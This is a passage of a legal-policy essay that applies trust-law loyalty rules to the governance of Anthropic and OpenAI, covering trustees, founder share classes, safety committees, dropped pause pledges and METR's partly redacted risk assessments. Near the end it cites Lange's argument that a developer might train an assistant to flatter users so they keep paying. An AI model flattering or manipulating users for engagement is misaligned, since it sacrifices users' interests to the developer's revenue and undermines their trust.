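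Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the company's safety staff wanted three more months to test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, the trustees could not order the delay.

The trustees could advise against the release. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees advise its board and leadership on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, the trustees could press the directors they had elected to overrule her, and replace any who refused. A new majority could then order the delay or appoint another chief executive. This power is serious but slow to use, and a company can start selling a model in an afternoon.

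The trustees might also hear about a release too late. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) says in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before the share offering, the trustees had a right to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That right may not have covered an ordinary release, in which a company sells access to a model rather than handing it to another company. Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such questions.

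Because the directors would make the decision, their shareholdings matter more than the trustees'. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" on the cover of its October filing but makes no such promise there about the directors they elect. Listed American companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares, and under section 365(c) owning such shares would not usually create a conflict by itself. A director with $4 million in Anthropic stock would lose $600,000 if a delay cut the price by 15%. The trustees could avoid this by electing only people who own no Anthropic shares and agree not to accept any.

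The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In early October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, because one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, and company law would probably not have treated his ordinary shareholding as one. So for several months, a founder with billions of dollars in shares could have decided an evenly split vote on a release.

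### The founders' share

Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Just before the offering closed, Anthropic issued one Class F share to the Founder LLC, a company that its seven founders own together. That share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce that percentage. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can control the result. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

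The Class F share separates control from profit only on paper. The share itself pays nothing, but the founders who control it also own roughly a tenth of the company through their other shares.

One rule ties control to wealth, since a founder can lose her place in the Founder LLC by selling too many shares, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on the draft filing. Investors may like this rule because it keeps the founders committed to the company. A trust lawyer would want the opposite, because a founder who sold all her shares to remove her conflict of interest could lose her say, while one who kept $20 billion in stock would not.

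Giving shares away doesn't necessarily mean giving up control of them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The charities get the money from those shares.

Anthropic chose this design because outside shareholders might push it to grow faster than is safe. In the draft filing, it described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It said it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had not built image or video generators, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders also promised in their letter to investors to keep advertising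 out of Claude.

These decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue, and they show that people with large stakes can turn money down. They are weaker evidence of how those people would handle a release that could decide whether Anthropic or a rival leads the market. Skipping video generation may also have been good business, since Anthropic's research produces the models it sells.

### Who can overrule the trustees

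*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors, meaning some share well above half, could end the trust.

Anthropic's charter contained no power to dissolve the trust when loops read it that October. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required consent from both the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. He concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

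In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive their own share class, Class E, which pays nothing and gives them a vote only on certain limited matters. On his reading, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the trustees. The people who could overrule the trustees work at the company, and many own its shares. Stokel-Walker notes that the structure is hard to change because several parties must agree.

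A high voting threshold would make an override rare, but the people voting would still have a conflict of interest. If the trustees used their majority to force a delay that cut the share price by 15%, the seven founders would together lose about $21 billion, and employees would lose money too.

The founders would need employees' support to remove the trust, which could still protect the trustees. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to help if the trust had stopped a dangerous release. OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, but they had heard little about the board's reasons. The trustees would have a better chance of winning employees' support if they explained their reasons early.

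The legal scholar Jesse Fried sees investors' power over a mission body differently. In a paper that Fortune discussed before the offering, he compared the "guardians" of the two companies' missions and preferred Anthropic's model, though he didn't think it had solved the underlying tension. He saw investors' power to terminate the trust as the key difference. That power makes sense for investors, because otherwise nobody could remove foolish or self-serving guardians. But if the trust is meant to benefit humanity, the people whose profits the guardians limit should not have the power to remove them. A court could remove guardians without that conflict of interest.

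The balance will change when the founders leave, because Class F starts to expire once two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair criticism, because a trustee with no shares may still not know whether a model was tested adequately. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security and public policy.

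### A fund with money but no votes

Anthropic has also set aside stock for the public through its Public Benefit Fund, which is meant to give money away. The fund owns non-voting Class N stock and holds about 5% of the company, or 6.5% by Vonk's figures. The figures may differ because only one counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options.

This structure keeps the public's money separate from the trustees' power. The fund gains if Anthropic rushes a profitable release, but it can't vote for one. The trustees can replace directors but gain nothing from the share price. If they also chose which causes received the fund's money, the separation would be weaker, because delaying a release would leave them with less to give.

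Five percent does very little to satisfy the no-profit rule. In *Rukhadze*, the court made disloyal fiduciaries hand over 75% of their profit and let them keep the rest for their work. Investors could fairly reply that most of the other 95% is theirs because they paid for their shares and promised humanity nothing. That argument doesn't apply to shares the founders received for running the company.

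### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. Under the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general, it does not have to share that power with founders or investors. It also has far more money than Anthropic's fund. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the total.

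If those shares rise in value, no director of the Foundation may keep the gain, and the Foundation must spend it on its mission. The no-profit rule requires a fiduciary to hand gains to the beneficiary, and here the beneficiary is the charity, which already holds the gain.

The Foundation nevertheless has a financial interest in the share price. A 15% fall would reduce the value of its equity by about $21 billion, roughly 500 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. Directors who hope to fund medical research with that money have an unselfish reason to dislike a delay.

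The grandson's trustee could face the same problem if his fund owned shares in a chemical plant beside his school. If the plant skipped a safety inspection, his fund would earn more while he breathed the fumes, and she would gain nothing herself. The conflict is between two ways of serving the boy, rather than between her interest and her duty, so the no-conflict rule in its usual form doesn't settle it. She has to decide what his money is for, and an investment that makes him ill can hardly serve that purpose.

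The Foundation could reduce this interest by selling its 26% stake in OpenAI Group, and it would still keep control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special Class N share that lets the Foundation control the company's board without that stake. (Anthropic's Class N has no such power.) A sale would take time, and the Foundation would want a high share price until it was complete. Once its money was in government bonds or a broad index fund, the Foundation could halt a release at much less cost to its own grants.

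OpenAI's argument that the shares align incentives works well for decisions that serve both the Foundation and the company, such as fixing a security flaw that would drive customers away.

### The abandoned profit cap

When OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in its October 2025 restructuring.

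Whether the charity lost by the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let *X* be the total that its owners ever receive, and *C* the sum of all the investors' caps. In a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit receives *X* − *C* once every cap has been reached, and nothing before that. With 26% of ordinary shares, it receives 0.26*X*. The old structure is better for it when

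*X* − *C* > 0.26*X*,

or when *X* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

If the caps came to $1 trillion, and OpenAI's owners received exactly that, the nonprofit would have nothing under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. If they received $10 trillion, it would have $9 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion under the new one. (The totals are illustrative. They leave out the Foundation's rights to more shares, which would narrow the second gap, and any later dilution.)

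So the nonprofit does better from ordinary success and worse from enormous success, the case the cap was meant for. Altman said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many companies. If he was right, enormous success had become less likely and the cap was worth less to the nonprofit. But if investors never expected to reach the cap, it would have cost them little, and OpenAI would have had less reason to remove it.

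This is the closest either company has come to the no-profit rule. All profit above a certain point was reserved for the mission, but below that point investors and staff had the same reason to want sales as shareholders in any company.

### Two boards and one safety committee

OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can directly stop the release of a model, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Even after approval, the committee can demand changes to the safety procedures or halt the release.

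In the power-grid case, the committee could impose the three-month delay itself. It would still rely on the company's staff, many of whom own shares, to run the tests and report the results.

All the committee's members except its chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the restructuring closed. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier plans that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

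Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the attorneys general's condition that, within a year, the Foundation have a second director who isn't on the company's board. Two such directors can't outvote the rest, but they can ask questions without having to defend the company's commercial plans.

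Directors can have interests of their own without owning any OpenAI shares. Altman runs OpenAI Group and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that supervises it, so his job and reputation are at stake in the Foundation's decisions. At the time of the restructuring, Bret Taylor chaired both boards and also ran Sierra, a start-up that sells customer-service software built partly on OpenAI's models. A director in that position might want a better model sooner for his own customers. He could withdraw from the decision if enough directors without such ties remained to make it.

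OpenAI's structure may not last. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI struggled to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter on "superstakeholders", gives a more general reason to doubt both designs. Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe how a company can end up pursuing profit even if most of its shareholders would prefer otherwise.

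Suppose a clean factory is worth $100 million and has 1,000 equal shareholders who dislike pollution. A buyer who plans to pollute offers $110 million, so each shareholder would gain $10,000 by selling. Many would refuse if the decision were theirs alone, but each knows that one refusal will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell and the factory pollutes.

Giving control to a body without shares is meant to prevent this, because nobody can buy the trustees' votes. The chapter's objection, based on OpenAI's 2023 crisis, is that superstakeholders can cause drift without votes because the company can't operate without them.

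Anthropic has superstakeholders too. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%. Neither can vote those shares on general matters, but both supply the company with computing power. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A trustee with no shares could vote for a delay without a personal financial conflict and only later learn that the vote had put that funding at risk.

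The argument has limits. An independent review found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the crisis was not simply a contest between safety and profit. The chapter itself also suggests using Anthropic's trust as a referee for safety-linked pay, which implies that people without shares can be useful even if they can't control everything. Still, the chapter shows that a company can't remove its commercial pressures by changing who elects the board.

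### The two structures under trust law

The table shows how the three rules would apply to each company, assuming that the company owes humanity a trustee's duty and that nobody has authorised the profits.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No-conflict | Trustees comply; founders and directors with shares do not | Foundation has no private interest, but its wealth depends on the share price; directors on both boards have divided duties |
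| No-profit | Trustees comply; founders would owe gains made from their position | Foundation complies; decision-makers with shares would owe gains made from their position |
| Best-interest | Company must justify each conflicted decision; directors may weigh profit against safety | Company must justify each conflicted decision; directors must ignore profit on safety questions |

Anthropic's controlling body has fewer conflicts of interest, while OpenAI's has more direct power over a release. Combining these advantages would mean either letting Anthropic's trustees halt a release themselves, or having OpenAI's Foundation sell its shares and fill its safety committee with people who serve on no other OpenAI board. Neither change would require staff to give up their equity.

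Under the best-interest rule, a company that released a model early would have to show that a prudent steward, knowing what the company knew then, would have done the same for humanity's sake. Its case would depend largely on records. At OpenAI, good evidence would be a written decision by the safety committee, made before the release with the test results attached. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be written advice from the trustees, who would need to see the results in time to give it.

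Outsiders would also need to read those records. Aprill says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law doesn't require it to publish much. Before the offering, loops made a similar complaint about Anthropic and asked it to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trustees can choose.

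## Which loyalty standard suits a steward that sells AI

Langbein's case for the best-interest rule depends on conditions that Lord Eldon's court lacked: full records, judges who can find the facts, and beneficiaries who hear about important decisions. Company law, which he thought should inform trust law, also relies on directors with no stake in a deal and on investors' freedom to sell. An AI company that wants the looser rule should be able to show that these conditions hold for decisions about AI.

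### Could a judge tell whether a release was prudent?

A judge can decide whether the café loan was prudent by looking up interest rates and reading the café's accounts. But whether releasing a model is prudent depends on what the model might do in millions of uses, and specialists disagree about how to interpret the tests.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic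 in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A judge relying on expert witnesses is unlikely to measure the speedup any better.

Langbein's test is easier than that, because the trustee only has to prove that the decision was prudent given what she knew. Judges often assess a surgeon's care by asking what other competent surgeons do, and AI has the beginnings of a professional standard. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess and limit potentially catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. But the companies wrote these frameworks themselves, so a court that relied on them would let the defendants set the test.

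### Records and disclosure

AI companies probably meet the condition about records best. Anthropic gave METR internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI, far more than most family trustees could produce. But in a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

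The public sees much less than METR did. In November METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

A loyal steward might well give the same reason, since publishing research methods could help less careful companies catch up. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead and its share price. Under Langbein's rule, the company could hardly prove its case in public while withholding the best evidence, even if it had a good reason to withhold it.

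Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

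The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Companies don't always withhold so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their businesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

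Someone could also read the secret evidence on the public's behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the November investigation, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Under trust law, a court can similarly appoint a representative for a child. METR had much of the access such a representative would need, but it can't sue or refuse consent on the public's behalf.

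### Colleagues without a stake, and a way out

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause shows why the fourth condition is hard to meet. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. A unanimous vote would be good evidence if the directors other than the founders had nothing to gain, but Anthropic's promise of financial independence covers its trustees, not its directors. Amodei has also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators may notice a bad decision but have no vote on it.

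The last condition, a way for beneficiaries to leave, is not met at all for humanity. A customer can cancel a subscription and an investor can sell. An employee can resign, as Jacob Coxon did over safety concerns before speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But someone in Lagos who has never used Claude has no subscription to cancel, even though an attack carried out with a stolen copy of the model could cut off her electricity. Leslie defended the strict rule partly because a trust's beneficiaries can't take their business elsewhere. Humanity is worse off than the grandson, who can at least ask a court to replace his trustee.

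### The argument from necessity

The best argument for the looser rule is that a steward can't do its job without selling AI, because frontier research needs enormous capital. In October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and it is hard to imagine donors supplying that.

Revenue may also give a steward influence over other companies. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company. The 11 frameworks that followed Anthropic's are some evidence for his view, although public pressure may also have led to them. A steward without revenue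 would fall behind and lose this influence to less careful rivals.

A strict ban on profit might leave no stewards. A company that accepted a duty to humanity would have to give up its profits, while a rival that didn't accept the duty could keep its own. Investors would fund the rival, and founders would learn to avoid the duty.

But judges designed the strict rule to exclude justifications like "we must sell to stay at the frontier". The neighbour might tell the court that her café has to stay open because, if she goes bankrupt, a worse trustee will take over the boy's money. That could be true, but it would also justify every loan she ever made to the café, and she knows better than anyone how close she is to bankruptcy. Langbein quotes an 1844 Illinois Supreme Court opinion that when two interests conflict, "all experience has shown, whose interests will be neglected and sacrificed."

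An AI company can use the necessity argument just as freely. It can defend every sale this way, because every sale brings in money and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had sold less. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In September 2026, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

The need for money also varies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering. The offering raised another $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is far more than its contracts require it to pay in the next year, so it could survive a few months of disappointing sales. However, Mowshowitz reads its October filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI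 to build better AI. If so, Anthropic is shorter of time than of money, and the necessity argument supports moving quickly.

Some stewards could probably survive under a strict rule, since it would still let a company sell AI and spend the revenue on its mission. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap on their returns, but the cap was too high to show whether investors would accept a low one.

### A break-even calculation

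Langbein thinks the decision to prohibit or allow a conflict should depend on how its dangers compare with its benefits. The following model is this reference's own illustration of that comparison when one mistake can do far more harm than a good decision does good.

Suppose that a share *h* of the conflicted decisions allowed by the looser rule each do harm *L*, and that the rest each bring benefit *B*. If the alternative is that none of these decisions happens, permission pays only if

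(1 − *h*)*B* > *hL*,

which is the same as requiring *h* to be less than *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, *h* must stay below 10/1,010, or about 1%. Out of 100 decisions, 99 good ones would bring 990 in benefit and one bad one would do 1,000 in harm. The table keeps *B* at 10 and varies the harm.

| Harm from each bad decision | Permission pays if the share of bad decisions is below |
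|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

The first row might describe a contract for office space, where a bad deal loses about as much as a good one gains. Releasing a model that could help someone attack a power grid belongs further down, though nobody knows how far. A company in the last row would need a record of tens of thousands of decisions to prove it was careful enough.

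The largest omission is what rivals would do. Suppose a less careful company would have caused the same harm in 90% of cases anyway. The steward's bad decision then adds only 100 to the expected harm, and the limit on *h* rises to 9.1%. But if the rival would also have provided 90% of the benefits, *B* falls to 1 and the limit returns to about 1%. The argument about careless rivals therefore helps a steward only if rivals would produce a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

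The model also treats the strict rule as blocking every decision. In practice, a committee without shares would approve many of the same releases, including some that went wrong. Only the releases it would have refused are evidence for or against the looser rule.

Averages are also a poor guide when some losses are permanent. If *h* is 0.5%, permission yields a net gain on average, but the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is about 39%. After a bad enough disaster, there may be no later decisions to make up the loss. The model also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, so a profit for investors can cancel out an injury to someone who never agreed to the risk.

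### Should a company slow down alone?

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in which it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only in limited circumstances.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that he also thought stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic added that governments now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves]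 to the mast".

People disagree about whether the original policy promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant accepted that an early explanation of such policies had mentioned escape clauses, but still thought it would be strange if a promise to delay "if needed" had an unstated condition that other companies delay too.

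On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) objects to the contrast between the company's safety branding and its conduct. The signatories include people who disagree about much else, such as Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies with the movement to speed AI up. Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, also signed.

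Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei still considered a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI would bring great benefits.

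He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. It would bar companies from training or deploying more capable models until safety had caught up, and make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself.

Under the best-interest rule, Anthropic would have a serious defence for dropping the pledge. If rivals keep going, a pause by one company might give humanity only a short delay and leave a less careful company in front. But Anthropic would have to prove that its lead makes AI safer overall, though much of the evidence is secret. It would also have to explain why it hadn't replaced the pledge with a promise of shorter delays. ABC News reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are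 rarely more than a few months apart. A company that could accept that delay in November might have been able to promise one in February. Kaplan could fairly answer that a short delay is very different from stopping.

Under the sole-interest rule, it doesn't matter how good these arguments are. Amodei owned billions of dollars in shares when he voted to remove a limit on his company's growth, and nobody entitled to speak for humanity had consented. If Anthropic were a trustee, a court could restore the pledge without deciding whether it was wise.

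The November delay was a conflicted decision too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, which made each founder's 240 million shares worth about $3.5 billion more. The delay may not have caused the rise, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Still, the rise shows that a delay doesn't always cost shareholders money. Under the strict rule, only the beneficiary can cancel a conflicted transaction, so humanity, as the beneficiary, could keep the November decision and undo the February one.

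Amodei's proposed law fits the strict rule better than either decision does, because it would let people other than AI shareholders set the limits. In effect, he is asking for approval in advance. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic, and the MisAnthropic signatories suspect the company of seeking rules that suit it. A market leader can benefit from rules that slow its challengers, but a wait triggered by much more powerful models would tend to affect the leader first. A trustee can draft the order she wants from a judge without being disloyal, as long as the judge also hears from the other side.

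### Duties to users

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over long periods. A user may tell an assistant about her health and come to rely on it, but she can't check how the developer trained it. Lange thinks the developer has undertaken to act for her by designing an assistant that seems to care about her interests, even if the terms of service deny it.

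This duty of loyalty allows the developer to run a profitable business and consider commercial factors, but not to sacrifice the user's interests to its own. It could charge her $20 a month, but it couldn't train the assistant to flatter her so that she renews. Lange is close to the strict rule on one point, since he thinks a developer that lets its interest in her engagement shape the assistant is disloyal even if no harm follows.

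He wants developers to eliminate such a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must keep it from affecting their judgement, for instance by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant. If that fails too, they must stop the activity. Langbein gives the example of Sears, which stopped paying commissions after investigators found in 1992 that employees at its car-repair centres were selling customers unneeded repairs. An AI developer may find it harder to eliminate its conflict, because the engagement it wants to stop rewarding can be closely tied to what it trains the model to achieve.

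Lange also wants outside reviewers to decide whether a developer is doing enough to detect harm to users. These reviewers would have no commercial tie to the developer and could publish their findings. METR had considerable access at Anthropic, but the company could redact any non-public information.

Lange's beneficiary is the user, not humanity. He deals with each user's relationship with the developer separately, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. A company could therefore be loyal to all its customers and still fail everyone else. An obedient model might serve a user who wants help breaking into a bank very well, but harm the bank. Users may also want a new model today when everyone else would be safer if the company waited three months.

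### Strict on safety, looser on trade

The conditions for the best-interest rule hold much better for ordinary trade than for safety decisions. A court can compare the price of a chip contract with other offers and order someone to repay the difference, and customers who dislike a subscription can cancel it. A sensible compromise would be to apply the best-interest rule to ordinary trade and the sole-interest rule to decisions about whether a model is safe to train, use internally or release.

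People who own shares could provide information for safety decisions but not make them. A body whose members own none would approve or delay the model, and the company could sell it after approval. This arrangement is consistent with much of the necessity argument, because sales would still pay for research. OpenAI already requires its directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but it doesn't bar them from owning shares.

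It would be hard to decide which rule applies. When Anthropic moves 100 engineers from building models to safety work, for example, it makes both a staffing decision and a safety decision. A company with a financial interest in the answer would be tempted to classify as much as possible as ordinary trade, so the body without shares should do the classifying and apply the strict rule in doubtful cases.

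Outside approval would also take time. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. A study that long would fit within a 90-day wait but not the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying. Applying a strict rule to every minor update would be unworkable, so the rule should cover only models much more capable than their predecessors.

The body without shares should also control changes to the rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rationalise when they are rushing to release a model, and wants a much higher bar for loosening rules while a release is pending. He accepts that some rules should become more lenient when good evidence supports it, since nobody would dare to make a strict rule that could never change. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision can be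 sensible with a new technology, but a trustee's duties would not constrain her much if she could revise them that often.

A company that adopted this arrangement alone could lose its lead. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the real test of Anthropic's promises will come if public benefit "becomes costly", and wondered whether competition from Chinese models would lead American companies to relax their safeguards. A law that applied to every American company would remove most of the disadvantage against American rivals. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait shortened the lead by 90 days, a lead of that size would be gone after two to four waits. After that, American companies that kept waiting would fall behind unless Chinese companies slowed down too.
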